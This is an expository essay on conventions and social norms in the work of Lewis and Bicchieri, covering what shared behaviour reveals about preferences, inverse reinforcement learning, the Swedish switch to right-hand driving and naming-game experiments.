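# Conventions, descriptive norms and social norms, and what they reveal about preferences

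## Why shared behaviour does not show what people want

Customs, conventions and social norms are patterns of behaviour that most members of a group share. They include habits of dress, rules of the road, table manners and ways of dividing money. Since the philosopher David Lewis published his account of convention in 1969, one line of research has explained such patterns by what individuals want and what they believe about one another. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has extended this approach by classifying the patterns according to the beliefs that keep them going.

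Conventions, descriptive norms and social norms are all behavioural regularities, meaning patterns of action that most members of a group show in a recurring type of situation. For example, people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, drivers in most countries keep to the right, and people who have money to divide with someone often split it equally. In each case, an observer might conclude from the shared behaviour that nearly everyone wants the same thing.

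That conclusion is about right for coats, since each person wants to keep warm. It is wrong for driving, because hardly anyone cares about the right-hand side as such, and each driver just wants to be on the side that the others use. For the equal split, it may be right or wrong, because people can make the same split for different reasons. Bicchieri (2016) points out in *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, that one person may divide the money equally because she wants to be fair, and another because she thinks others expect it of her.

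The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a practice, because a campaign that works on one kind of shared behaviour can fail on another. It also matters to people who design preference learners, systems that infer what people want from what they do.

### Games and equilibria

Game theory gives us a compact way to describe these differences. A game describes a situation in which each person's result can depend on what the others do. It lists the players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. The payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is from that player's point of view.

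Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely; otherwise they collide or have to stop. In the table, the first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

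An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which nobody gains by changing their own action alone. We can test any cell of the payoff table by checking whether each player would gain by switching. If both drivers keep right, either driver's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if they alone moved to the left, so this is an equilibrium. Both keeping left is an equilibrium for the same reason. A situation like this, with several stable outcomes in which each person does best by fitting in with the others, is a coordination game.

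In the coat case, each person gets 1 for being warm and 0 for being cold, so wearing a coat earns 1 and going without earns 0, whatever the other person wears. Unlike the driving game, this game has only one equilibrium, in which both people wear coats, and neither needs a belief about the other to reach it. But an observer sees only one outcome of each game, two people driving on the right in one and two people wearing coats in the other. The games differ in the payoffs for the other outcomes, which rarely or never occur.

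If payoffs are just dollars, a person dividing money does best by keeping more than half, so something besides money must explain an equal split. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) associates social norms with mixed-motive games, in which people could gain together but each is tempted to act against the others' interest.

### Beliefs about others

Bicchieri's classification relies mainly on two kinds of belief about other people. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in the group do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others in the group think one ought to do. Both differ from a personal normative belief, which is a person's own view of what people ought to do.

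Survey questions can make the distinction clearer. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) proposes questions for communities where girls marry young. One asks how many out of 100 local women aged 18 to 25 married before they were 18, which measures an empirical expectation. Another asks whether it is good that some girls marry before 18, which measures a personal normative belief. A third asks how many out of 100 local men aged 40 or over think it is good, which measures a normative expectation. A father could answer "nearly all", "no" and "nearly all", in which case his daughter's early marriage would be weak evidence of his own views.

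People often do things they disapprove of. *Diagnosing Norms* cites a UNICEF study of violence against children in which, in the median country, half of the caregivers who disapproved of physical punishment used it anyway. They may have feared their neighbours' judgement, but the figure alone cannot establish this. A parent might also lose her temper, or know no other way to discipline a child.

The word "ought" can express prudence or duty. Most people would say that drivers ought to keep to the side that everyone else uses, meaning that this is the safe thing to do. When people say that someone ought to divide a cake equally, they usually mean that the person has a duty to the others at the table. Bicchieri reserves the term "normative expectation" for beliefs about the second kind of ought. She also notes that the relevant "others" may be a small or scattered set of people. A young woman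 in Philadelphia who follows fashion may care a good deal about what a certain crowd in her own city wears and not at all about what women wear in New Orleans.

Beliefs lead people to act only in combination with preferences. Bicchieri uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, all things considered, which may differ from what a person likes. Someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla in this sense. A preference is unconditional if it holds whatever the person expects of others, as when someone splits money equally out of a private commitment to fairness. It is conditional if it holds only when the person has certain expectations about others, as when someone splits money equally but would keep more if she learned that everybody else did.

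### The counterfactual test

To find out whether the preference behind a shared behaviour depends on expectations, Bicchieri asks whether a person would still act this way if she no longer expected others to, and whether she would if she no longer believed others thought it right. If she would in both cases, her preference is unconditional. If she would stop in either case, her expectations were helping to sustain the behaviour.

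Bicchieri writes that she would keep brushing her teeth even if most people stopped, because she finds it sanitary and likes the taste of mint toothpaste. She also wears a winter coat in Pittsburgh, where she expects other people to wear coats, and they expect her to wear one and would be puzzled if she did not. A survey would show an almost perfect correlation between these expectations and behaviour. But the expectations exist because people wear coats, and do not cause them to. Bicchieri saw a small natural test of this while teaching at Carnegie Mellon University, where many computer science students walked through the snow in T-shirts, shorts and flip-flops. Their colleagues stared at them but kept their own coats on.

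Both practices are therefore customs, which are regularities in which each person has an independent reason to act. Customs come closest to showing that people want the same thing, but only at the right level of detail. People wear a warm coat because of the cold, but its length and cut may follow fashion, which people adopt partly because others do. An observer who sees a whole city in long black coats therefore can't conclude that each person independently likes that style.

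A custom can also harm the people who follow it. Where water is scarce and there are no latrines, open defecation is a custom in Bicchieri's sense because it meets a need each person has regardless of what others do. But it spreads disease, so people may want the convenience without wanting the practice to continue. Replacing it with latrines takes a joint effort, in which each person's choice starts to depend on the others'.

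The reverse mistake is also possible, since a norm can shape behaviour even when nobody acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) discusses the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers. They hunted alone so that they would not have to share the catch, and, as *The Rules We Live By* adds, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. On Turnbull's account, the Ik had rules about sharing and avoided one another so that those rules would not apply, but someone who recorded only their movements might conclude that they liked solitude and had no such rules.

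The easier way to run the counterfactual test is to ask people what they would do. Bicchieri regards this as less precise than an experiment, and people may not know the answer. Someone who tells the truth by habit may never have considered whether he would still do so among habitual liars. The better way is to run an experiment that changes people's expectations and observe what they do.

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) describe an online task in which each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Participants began with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The rule in the instructions was to wait for green, but nothing stopped anyone from going through on red, and doing so harmed nobody. Among participants who first answered questions about how the payments worked, 58 per cent waited anyway.

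That figure describes the regularity and says nothing about the reasons for it. So the researchers asked another 159 people to decide whether they would wait in each of five scenarios, which ran from almost nobody else following the rule to almost everybody doing so. The answers split as follows:

- 20 per cent waited in every scenario.
- 34 per cent never waited.
- 31 per cent waited only once enough others did.
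- 15 per cent showed no steady pattern.

A separate group of 158 people decided whether to wait at different levels of disapproval of rule-breaking. Of these, 19 per cent always waited, 29 per cent never did, and 30 per cent waited only once disapproval reached a certain level.

When nearly everyone waits at the light, the people waiting include some who would wait even if nobody else did and some who would not. The experiment does not fully separate these groups because different people answered the two sets of questions. Someone who waited however many others broke the rule might still have broken it if nobody had disapproved. But the result does show that people can behave the same way for different reasons, even in a setting this simple.

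### Five kinds of regularity

The test yields a rough classification. In the table, "needed" means that people would stop preferring the action if they lost that expectation.

| Kind | Empirical expectation | Normative expectation | Why people act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | Not needed | Not needed | It meets a need each person has |
| Convention | Needed | Not needed | Each does best by matching the others |
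| Descriptive norm | Needed | Not needed | They want to imitate others or coordinate with them |
| Social norm | Needed | Needed | Others do it and think one ought to |
| Moral norm | Not needed | Not needed | They are committed to the rule itself |

Bicchieri treats conventions as a special case of descriptive norms, so their rows have the same entries. Customs and moral norms also match in the two middle columns but differ in personal normative beliefs.

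Real practices do not always fit one category. A dress code can be an optional fashion in an office and a strict rule, enforced by punishment, in a gang. Several motives can also sustain the same practice. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of hand-washing, drawn from the philosophers Henderson and Graham. Many people wash their hands to protect their own health, which makes the practice a custom. But people who are already ill gain little from it, and may wash on condition that others do their part. It then makes more sense to ask how much of the practice each motive explains than to choose a single label.

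### Working backwards from behaviour

Economists have long used the revealed-preference approach, which holds that a person who chooses A when B was available has shown a preference for A, whatever her motive. The approach is attractive because observers can see choices but not motives. Bicchieri objects that motives affect what people do next. Suppose two people cooperate with a stranger, one from pure altruism and the other from a norm of cooperation. Their choices reveal the same preference. If both then learn that the stranger has cheated, the altruist will go on cooperating, while the norm follower may well stop.

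Inverse reinforcement learning applies a similar idea in computer science. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives situations and actions a numerical score, and trains a system to behave in ways that score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour, assumes it is roughly the best way to get what the person wants, and infers a reward function that would explain it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note that no such method can recover the exact reward function, because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

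A common model allows for human error by making the probability of an action *a* proportional to exp(β*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is the reward for the action and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the driving example, one candidate reward function gives a driver 1 for keeping right and 0 for keeping left, whatever others do. Another gives 1 for matching the other drivers and 0 for failing to. In France, where the others keep right, both candidates imply that a driver keeps right with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), so more footage of the same kind will never favour one over the other. Footage of the driver in England could, because the first candidate implies that she will probably keep right there and the second that she will probably keep left.

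The mistake is harmless for predicting ordinary traffic in France, but people usually want a learned reward function so that a system can act on it in situations the data did not cover.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, attributes part of the difficulty of inferring what people want to how those wants are represented. A man who takes a tin of anchovies off a shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A utility function only ranks outcomes, so it can record that a woman values both a flu vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she wants the vaccination in order to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes that learners model people's beliefs and the links between their values. Such a model could represent keeping right as a means of avoiding a crash, given a belief about where other drivers will be. For the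 equal split, it would also need people's beliefs about what others think is right, which a record of who divided what with whom does not contain.

A regularity in behaviour is evidence for some preferences and leaves others open. Wearing coats in winter suggests that people want to keep warm, but not what they like in a coat. Driving on the right suggests that drivers want to avoid collisions, but not which side they would choose if they could start again. When someone splits money equally, something mattered more to them on that occasion than the extra money. To find out whether it was fairness or other people's opinion, someone has to change what the divider expects and see whether the split changes.

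## Driving on one side of the road: Lewis's account of convention

In his 1969 book *Convention*, Lewis used driving and ten other cases to explain how people can follow a convention they never agreed on. The other cases include two people rowing a boat in rhythm, campers spreading out to look for firewood, and traders accepting coins because other traders do.

Lewis was most interested in language. Words seem to mean what they do by convention, since English speakers could have used "big" to mean small. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that people could not have agreed on the first words, because they would have needed a language to agree in. Lewis replied that a convention consists of certain preferences and expectations, and that an agreement is only one way of producing them.

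### The definition

Lewis started with a rough definition and then tightened it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the strict version, which has five clauses. In a country where people drive on the right, they come to this:

1. Every driver keeps right.
2. Every driver expects all the others to keep right.
3. All the drivers rank the possible combinations of sides in roughly the same way.
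4. If all the drivers but one keep right, everyone wants the last one to keep right too.
5. The same goes for the left. If all the drivers but one kept left, everyone would want the last one to join them.

These facts must also be common knowledge among the drivers. Roughly, this means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Wearing a coat in winter satisfies the first two clauses but fails the fifth, because a person would prefer to wear a coat even if everyone else went without one.

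The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, in the sense that people could have solved the same problem another way, though not necessarily as well. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents settled on a rule that the original caller would ring back. They could have left calling back to the person who had received the call, or to the older of the two. Either rule would have been slightly less convenient, because the original caller knew where to find the number. Lewis still counted the Oberlin rule as a convention, because residents would have followed a different one if enough of their neighbours had.

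Lewis took the same view of laws. The police punish people who drive on the wrong side, which gives each driver a reason to keep right whatever the other drivers do. But Lewis wrote that if he expected the others to be on the left he would be there too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". The threat of a fine makes keeping right a little more attractive, but everyone keeping left would still be a solution.

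Under the strict definition, a single drunk driver on the wrong side would mean the country had no convention. Lewis so settled on a looser version, which *The Rules We Live By* quotes in a note. It requires that, in almost every instance of the situation, almost everyone conforms and expects almost everyone else to. Almost everyone must also want any additional person to conform, provided that almost everyone already does.

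### Wanting the others to conform

In a Nash equilibrium, the ordinary kind in game theory, nobody can gain by changing only their own action. Lewis's fourth clause describes a stricter kind, which he called a coordination equilibrium. Nobody in it would have done better if any one person, themselves or somebody else, had acted differently. When two drivers meet and both keep right, driver A loses by swerving left, and loses just as much if driver B swerves.

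Lewis showed the difference with an example about clothes. Suppose the guests at a party all want to dress like the majority and want the others to do so too. Dressing alike is then a coordination equilibrium. Now suppose many of the guests are nasty people who want to dress like the majority but would enjoy sneering at a few badly dressed guests. Dressing alike is still a Nash equilibrium, because nobody wishes they had dressed differently themselves. But the nasty guests wish someone else had dressed differently, so Lewis did not count their dress code as a convention.

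Someone watching would see the same clothes at both parties. The difference would show only when a guest arrived in the wrong outfit, because the friendly guests would be sorry for him and the nasty ones would be delighted.

Lewis allowed people's interests to differ somewhat. Two friends who want to meet may each have a favourite place, as long as meeting matters much more than where they meet. But he required at least two coordination equilibria in which each person would do strictly worse by deviating alone, because people would usually have little trouble finding the equilibrium if there were only one.

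### Precedent and salience

The best side for a driver with these preferences depends on how likely she thinks the others are to keep right. If matching them is worth 1 to her and failing to match is worth 0, she does best to keep right when she thinks the others are more than 50 per cent likely to. Suppose instead that matching on the left is worth 2, while matching on the right is still worth 1. If she thinks the others will keep right with probability *p*, keeping right is worth *p* to her and keeping left is worth 2(1 − *p*), so she does best to keep right only if *p* is above two-thirds.

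In some situations people can never be confident enough that everyone else will do their part. Lewis imagined a millionaire who promises to share his fortune equally among a thousand people if each sends him $10. If even one fails to pay, he keeps whatever he has received. All thousand would gain if they all paid, but no sensible person would count on the other 999 to pay.

People can get the confidence they need by talking to one another. When they can't talk, they may still succeed by choosing a solution that stands out, which Lewis called salient. He drew on experiments by the economist Thomas Schelling, whose subjects had to make matching choices without communicating and often did much better than chance. Even a uniquely bad solution will work if everyone notices it and expects the others to notice it.

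Precedent is the most common source of salience. Two friends who met at a certain café last week will probably go back there if they lose touch, because each expects the other to remember it. The precedent need not be real. Lewis pointed out that if you and I had heard a story about people who lost each other on the subway and met up at Charles Street, we might both go there if we lost each other on the subway.

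A single precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line went dead, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line goes dead. If the precedent was that I ring back, I should ring you, but if it was that the original caller rings back, I should wait. Further cases usually remove the ambiguity, because only one of the two descriptions will fit them all.

Someone who has driven around the United States has seen thousands of cars on the right and almost none on the left. She can infer that the driver coming towards her has seen much the same. So both keep right, and anyone who sees them pass has one more example to go by. A convention can persist in this way even if the first few drivers chose their side by chance. The side people drive on is therefore better evidence of what earlier drivers did than of what today's drivers prefer.

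### What common knowledge adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains the idea with a class of students who have each learned privately that their teacher will be late. Each may think that no one else knows. If one of them says it aloud, they all know that the others know, and they all know that too.

Coordination seems to need something like common knowledge. You and I will each keep right if we expect the other to. So to predict what you will do, I need some idea of what you expect of me, which depends partly on what you think I expect of you. If it were common knowledge that everyone keeps right, we would have no doubts at any level of this chain of expectations.

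Nobody can think an endless series of thoughts, and Lewis doubted that people often go beyond about four levels. He therefore described common knowledge in terms of what people have reason to believe, whether or not they actually believe it. Long experience of traffic on the right can supply such reasons without limit. It gives each driver reason to believe that people keep right and that the others have had the same experience. If the drivers know that they all draw conclusions in the same way, each can work out what the others will conclude from it, including what they will conclude about her. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", since what people have reason to believe in this way might not be knowledge, or even true. Cubitt and Sugden, in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), reconstruct his reasoning and argue that game theorists overlooked some of its most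 valuable parts when they later developed the idea independently.

The condition rules out some regularities that look like conventions. Suppose every driver in a country wants only to match the others, but each believes that all the others prefer the right-hand side and would stay there whatever anyone else did. Traffic would look normal, but driving on the right would not be a convention in Lewis's sense, because the drivers would be wrong about one another's preferences.

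It is more doubtful that people need common knowledge to keep a convention going. *The Rules We Live By* separates how people settle on a solution from why they stick to it. Once everyone drives on the right, a driver will keep right if she expects the others to and wants to match them, even if she has no view about what they think she thinks.

### What the traffic reveals

We can work out what an observer may conclude about drivers' preferences. A driver's payoff is *u*(own side, others' side), so *u*(L,R) is what she gets by keeping left while the others keep right. The four possible payoffs are *u*(R,R), *u*(L,R), *u*(L,L) and *u*(R,L).

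Suppose that everyone in a country drives on the right, and that each driver knows this and chooses the better side for herself. The others are on the right, so she is choosing between *u*(R,R) and *u*(L,R). Since she keeps right, we may conclude that

*u*(R,R) ≥ *u*(L,R).

We learn nothing about the other two payoffs, because she never faces traffic on the left. Here are three sets of payoffs that fit equally well:

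| | *u*(R,R) | *u*(L,R) | *u*(L,L) | *u*(R,L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure matching** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Love of the right** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Matching, with the left better for all** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows are the reward functions from the earlier example of France and England. Drivers with the payoffs in the bottom row would also move to the left if everyone else did, and would be happy about the change.

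Now suppose the observer visits a second country, where everyone drives on the left. By the same reasoning, drivers there must have payoffs for which

*u*(L,L) ≥ *u*(R,L).

If people in the two countries have the same tastes, this rules out love of the right, because 0 is not greater than or equal to 1. Both kinds of matching remain possible. Matching on the right could still be better for everyone, because a driver chooses only her own side of the road, so neither inequality compares *u*(R,R) with *u*(L,L). Complete indifference also fits, although it would be an odd coincidence if a whole country of indifferent drivers chose the same side.

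More evidence about individual drivers would help only to a limited extent. On a road where nobody was sure of the rule, a driver who cared only about matching the others would keep right if she was more than half sure that they would. A driver who valued matching on the left twice as much as matching on the right would need to be more than two-thirds sure. An observer who knew how sure the drivers were could tell the two apart.

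But suppose that traffic on the left is quieter, so that a pure matcher gains an extra 1 whenever the others keep left, whichever side she takes. Then *u*(L,L) is 2 and *u*(R,L) is 1. Everyone would be better off if all the traffic moved to the left. Yet this driver makes the same choices as a pure matcher who does not mind noise, because her choice does not affect whether she gets the extra 1. No record of which side people choose, however long, could show that everyone would prefer to switch.

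The payoffs also leave out why she values matching. She may be afraid of being hurt, unwilling to hurt others, or worried about a fine.

Lewis (1976), in *Convention: Reply to Jamieson*, warned that conditional preferences like these might change if the condition came true. A person who now prefers to keep left on condition that others do is comparing two possible situations as she sees them today. Odysseus wanted to be tied to the mast on condition that he could hear the Sirens, but he knew that once he heard them he would want to be set free. Similarly, people who have driven on the left for years may have grown to like it, so their choices need not show what they would have wanted beforehand.

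### Sweden changes sides

The comparison between two countries depends on people in both having the same tastes. If the British loved driving on the left and the French loved driving on the right, their tastes could explain which side they use, even if they didn't care about matching other drivers. A country that changes sides provides a better test, because most of the drivers are the same people before and after.

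Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left, although most of their cars had the steering wheel on the left, as cars in right-driving countries do, and neighbouring Norway and Finland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to change anyway, and traffic throughout the country moved to the right early in the morning of 3 September 1967.

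Many of the people who had voted for the left were now driving on the right. If they preferred the left for its own sake, that preference was weaker than their reasons to follow the law and the other cars. The switch does not show which of these reasons mattered more, because the law and the traffic changed sides together. Lewis gives his own opinion in his remark about the highway patrol, and most drivers would probably agree with him.

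A voter in the referendum was choosing a side for everyone, so she could compare *u*(L,L) with *u*(R,R), which no driver can do on the road. But she also had to consider that switching would require new road signs and rebuilt junctions, and would cause accidents while people got used to it. If these drawbacks lowered the value of switching by *c*, she had reason to vote for the left whenever *u*(L,L) was greater than *u*(R,R) − *c*. A pure matcher, for whom both sides are worth 1, would vote to stay on the left if *c* was above zero. So would someone who thought the right was better, but by less than *c*. The result shows that most voters did not want to switch, but not how many of them preferred driving on the left.

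### Conventions that people ignore

Critics have questioned nearly every part of Lewis's definition. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that a convention can exist even when few people follow it. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is a social circle that has a convention of sending a thank-you note after a dinner party, although hardly anyone still does. This is not a convention under Lewis's definition, which requires almost everyone to conform.

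Lewis had already answered a similar example from another critic, Dale Jamieson. In it, an office had a "convention" of numbering pages in the upper right-hand corner, but everyone disregarded it. Lewis suggested that people might call this a convention because they hoped it would become one, much as the followers of a deposed king still call him king. On this view, "convention" has a central meaning, which his definition captures, and some looser uses that depend on it.

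Gilbert also argued that a convention concerns what people should do as well as what they do. Lewis had expected an objection of this kind, and argued that conventions tend to become norms. When nearly everyone drives on the right, other people expect and want me to do the same, and I want to as well, for my own safety. Other things being equal, I ought to do what suits both my own preferences and other people's, so I ought to keep right. If I don't, people will see that I am acting against their interests and my own, and may reproach or distrust me.

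Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency. A group could meet all of Lewis's conditions without anyone blaming those who break the rule. The argument also explains little about the thank-you notes, because it assumes that nearly everyone conforms. A host might still feel slighted when no note arrives, and someone who only counted the notes wouldn't know.

Guala (2013), in *The normativity of Lewis conventions*, doubts that Lewis was merely analysing what people ordinarily mean by "convention", and argues that empirical data should decide whether Lewis's theory is a good one. He concludes from such data that the theory misses an important aspect of real conventions. This objection is stronger than Gilbert's example, because Lewis could reject an appeal to ordinary usage by saying, as he did in his book, that he had only set out to analyse his own concept.

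### Conventions without known alternatives

The philosopher Tyler Burge accepted that conventions have alternatives but denied that people who follow a convention must know about the alternatives. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as part of their religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that they still speak it by convention because the language is arbitrary, even though they don't know it. It developed through historical accident, and they could have learned a different one with about the same effort.

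Lewis's reply to Jamieson partly answers this. Jamieson had pointed out that people rarely think of eating soup without a spoon. Lewis agreed that they use spoons out of habit, but said that the habit lasts only because they expect others to use spoons and prefer to eat as others do. If he ever expected everyone else to pour soup into their mouths through funnels, he said, other ways of eating it would occur to him at once. A person can have such preferences and expectations without having consciously considered them.

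Burge's islanders are a harder case because they wrongly believe that no other language is possible. Each of them might still prefer to speak another language if everyone else did. But Lewis's account also requires this preference to be common knowledge, and the islanders have little reason to attribute it to one another. Burge's version is more useful to an observer because it doesn't depend on what people say about their own practice. If the islanders told a visitor that they could not speak any other way, she would learn what they believe, but not what they would do among speakers of another language.

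Other philosophers doubt that every practice is either arbitrary or not. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argue that a solution may be more or less arbitrary, depending on how likely people were to arrive at it and how likely it is to last. Cailin O'Connor has proposed a measure based on the first factor. On her view, nearly every solution is at least a little conventional. Driving on the right would be highly arbitrary if driving on the left had been just as likely, and less arbitrary if right-handedness or the design of vehicles had favoured one side from the start.

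### Property, favours and traffic lights

The economist Robert Sugden objected to the requirement that people must want one another to conform. One of his examples is property. Suppose that two people both want something worth 2. If they share it, each gets 1. If one is ready to fight and the other gives way, the fighter gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both fight, suppose that they do so much damage that each ends up with −1. (The Stanford Encyclopedia puts the payoff from a fight at ½ each, but then fighting would be the better choice whatever the other person did, and the example would not work.)

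If people follow the rule "fight if you already have the thing, and give way if you don't", nobody gains by breaking it alone, so the rule is a Nash equilibrium. An owner who offered to share would get 1 instead of 2, and a non-owner who fought would get −1 instead of 0. But the non-owner would prefer the owner to share, because the non-owner would then get 1 instead of 0. The rule is therefore not a coordination equilibrium, and not a convention in Lewis's sense.

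Sugden's other example is an exchange of favours. Two academics swap houses every summer, and each would save trouble by leaving the other's house in a mess. In any single summer this game has no coordination equilibrium, because if both leave a mess, each wishes the other had tidied up. Yet they may settle into a lasting practice in which each looks after the other's house as long as the other does the same.

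Lewis treated the division of land as a possible convention, but only on the assumption that nobody ever thinks it worthwhile to take someone else's share. Sugden's example drops that assumption. A defender of Lewis could say that the two use the word "convention" differently, and that Lewis's book supports the narrower use on the grounds that real conflicts of interest make these cases more like other kinds of rule than like driving. Such conflicts also limit what we can infer about preferences from behaviour. We can infer that a driver who keeps right wants to be on the same side as the others, but only that a landless man who stays off a field would rather stay off than fight for it. He may dislike the whole arrangement.

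The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have proposed a broader definition, which covers the property rule. They treat conventions as correlated equilibria, an idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann. In a correlated equilibrium, people base their actions on a shared signal, and nobody gains by being the only one to ignore it.

Suppose two friends want to have dinner together, but A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's. If they meet at Luigi's, A gets 2 and B gets 1. If they meet at Fabio's, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If they miss each other, both get 0. Always going to the same restaurant would be unfair to one of them. They could instead each choose at random, with A going to Luigi's two-thirds of the time and B going there one-third of the time. Neither could then do better by changing only their own odds, but they would miss each other 5/9 of the time. They would meet at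 each restaurant with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so each friend would get 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3 on average.

They can do much better by tossing one coin and both going to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails. They always meet, and each gets an average of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/2. Drivers at a junction use a traffic light in a similar way to settle who goes and who waits. In the property rule, the signal is that one person already has the thing.

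An observer who does not know about the signal might see the two friends dine at each restaurant about half the time and conclude that neither has a favourite, when in fact they prefer different restaurants.

### Bicchieri's definition

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri keeps Lewis's idea that conventions solve coordination problems but drops much of the rest. A descriptive norm counts as a convention if two conditions hold for a large enough part of the group:

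- Each person expects enough of the others to follow the rule.
- The situation is a coordination game in which, at every equilibrium, each person would do strictly worse by deviating alone.

This definition does not require common knowledge, or that followers know one another's preferences. Lewis's fifth clause required alternatives, but here they come from the game, which must have more than one equilibrium. The language of Burge's islanders would therefore count as a convention, as long as they expect their neighbours to speak it and would do worse by speaking another. "Enough of the others" can also vary from person to person, since one may follow a rule when half the group does and another only when nearly everyone does.

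Conventions differ from simple imitation because each person would do strictly worse by deviating from a convention. If a fashionable woman does not care whether anyone copies her, her imitators are following a descriptive norm but not a convention, because only they are trying to match.

Bicchieri also drops Lewis's requirement that everyone want everyone else to conform to a convention. Her example is a trader on the floor of a stock exchange who uses hand signals to show how many shares she wants to buy. The trader needs the system to exist, but she does not mind if another trader makes up his own signals, since only he loses by it. On the road, a person who ignores the rule puts others in danger, so people want everyone to follow it and blame those who do not. Bicchieri expects conventions to turn into social norms when breaking them endangers others in this way.

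This gives another way to understand Gilbert's thank-you notes. For Bicchieri, as for Lewis, a convention that nobody follows no longer exists. But a social norm can exist without being followed, as long as enough people know the rule and would prefer to follow it if they had the right expectations about others. If Gilbert's dinner guests would write notes once they believed that others write them and think it right to do so, they still have a social norm about notes, even though nobody writes them.

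It also means that the standard example of a convention may no longer be purely a convention. A driver who keeps right avoids both a collision and the anger of everyone she would have endangered. Either reason alone would make *u*(R,R) greater than *u*(L,R), so watching her drive will not show how much the anger matters to her.

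## Naming games: conventions formed by people and by language models

In the naming game, players who cannot talk to each other try to give the same thing the same name. By repeating the game, researchers can test on a small scale whether a different convention could have formed, which they cannot do for the side of the road a country drives on.

### How the game works

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited players online and put them through about 30 rounds. Each round had four steps:

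1. The computer paired each player at random with one of her contacts.
2. Both players saw a picture of the same face and typed a name for it, without seeing what the other was typing.
3. If the names matched, each player earned $0.50. If not, each lost $0.25, unless she had nothing to lose.
4. Each player saw what her partner had typed, and then got a new partner.

The face stayed the same throughout the game. Players did not know how many others were taking part, and there was no reward for agreement across the whole group.

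Suppose a player, whose only evidence is what earlier partners typed, thinks her next partner will type "Sarah" with probability *b*. Typing "Sarah" is then worth 50*b* − 25(1 − *b*) = 75*b* − 25 cents on average. This rises with *b*, so she does best to type whichever name she thinks her partner is most likely to type, even if she dislikes it.

Theorists have studied an even simpler version, which De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. Each agent keeps a list of words, and a speaker picks one from its list. If the listener has the word too, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. When any two agents can meet, the number of meetings needed for everyone to agree grows roughly as *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of agents. A group twice as large therefore needs about 2.8 times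 as many meetings in total, or about 1.4 times as many per agent.

### Who meets whom

Centola and Baronchelli varied the players' contacts. In some groups of 24, each player met only her four nearest neighbours, as if they all lived along a street. In others, each had four contacts chosen at random. In the rest, anyone could meet anyone.

Players on the "street" did well at first, with some groups matching half the time by round 4. But they never matched more than 75 per cent of the time, because clusters of neighbours had settled on different names and kept to them. Groups with scattered contacts stalled in the same way. In both arrangements, only a third of the players, on average, used the most popular name.

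Groups in which any two players could meet started more slowly. Players rarely met the same partner again, so no cluster could settle on a name of its own. One name then spread quickly, and everyone was using it by round 22 at the latest. The pattern was the same with 48 players, and a single group of 96 agreed in about the same time as the groups of 24.

The computer had put players in their places at random, so the different names at the two ends of the street came from who met whom. Someone who didn't know this might think that the people at each end had different tastes.

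The results also support Bicchieri's decision to drop Lewis's requirement of common knowledge. After the game, every player in the freely mixing groups who answered a survey could give the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it.

### Overturning a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues later tried to change a convention after it had formed (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). They placed 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30 and let each group agree on a name. Then they added confederates who used the same new name in every round, whatever their partners did.

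In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, only 6 per cent of the other players, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 per cent or more, most of the others adopted it. Uptake was between 72 and 100 per cent when confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent of the group. In one matched pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, most of the other players adopted the new name only in the group with the extra confederate.

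We can see roughly why the change is so abrupt from the researchers' model, in which players use whichever name seems most likely to succeed, given the partners they remember. A memory of about 12 rounds fitted the data well. A player with that memory will switch once at least seven of her last 12 partners have used the new name. While all the ordinary players still use the old name, the chance of this at any moment is about 0.07 per cent if confederates make up 15 per cent of the group, and about 1.4 per cent if they make up 25 per cent. Each player who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

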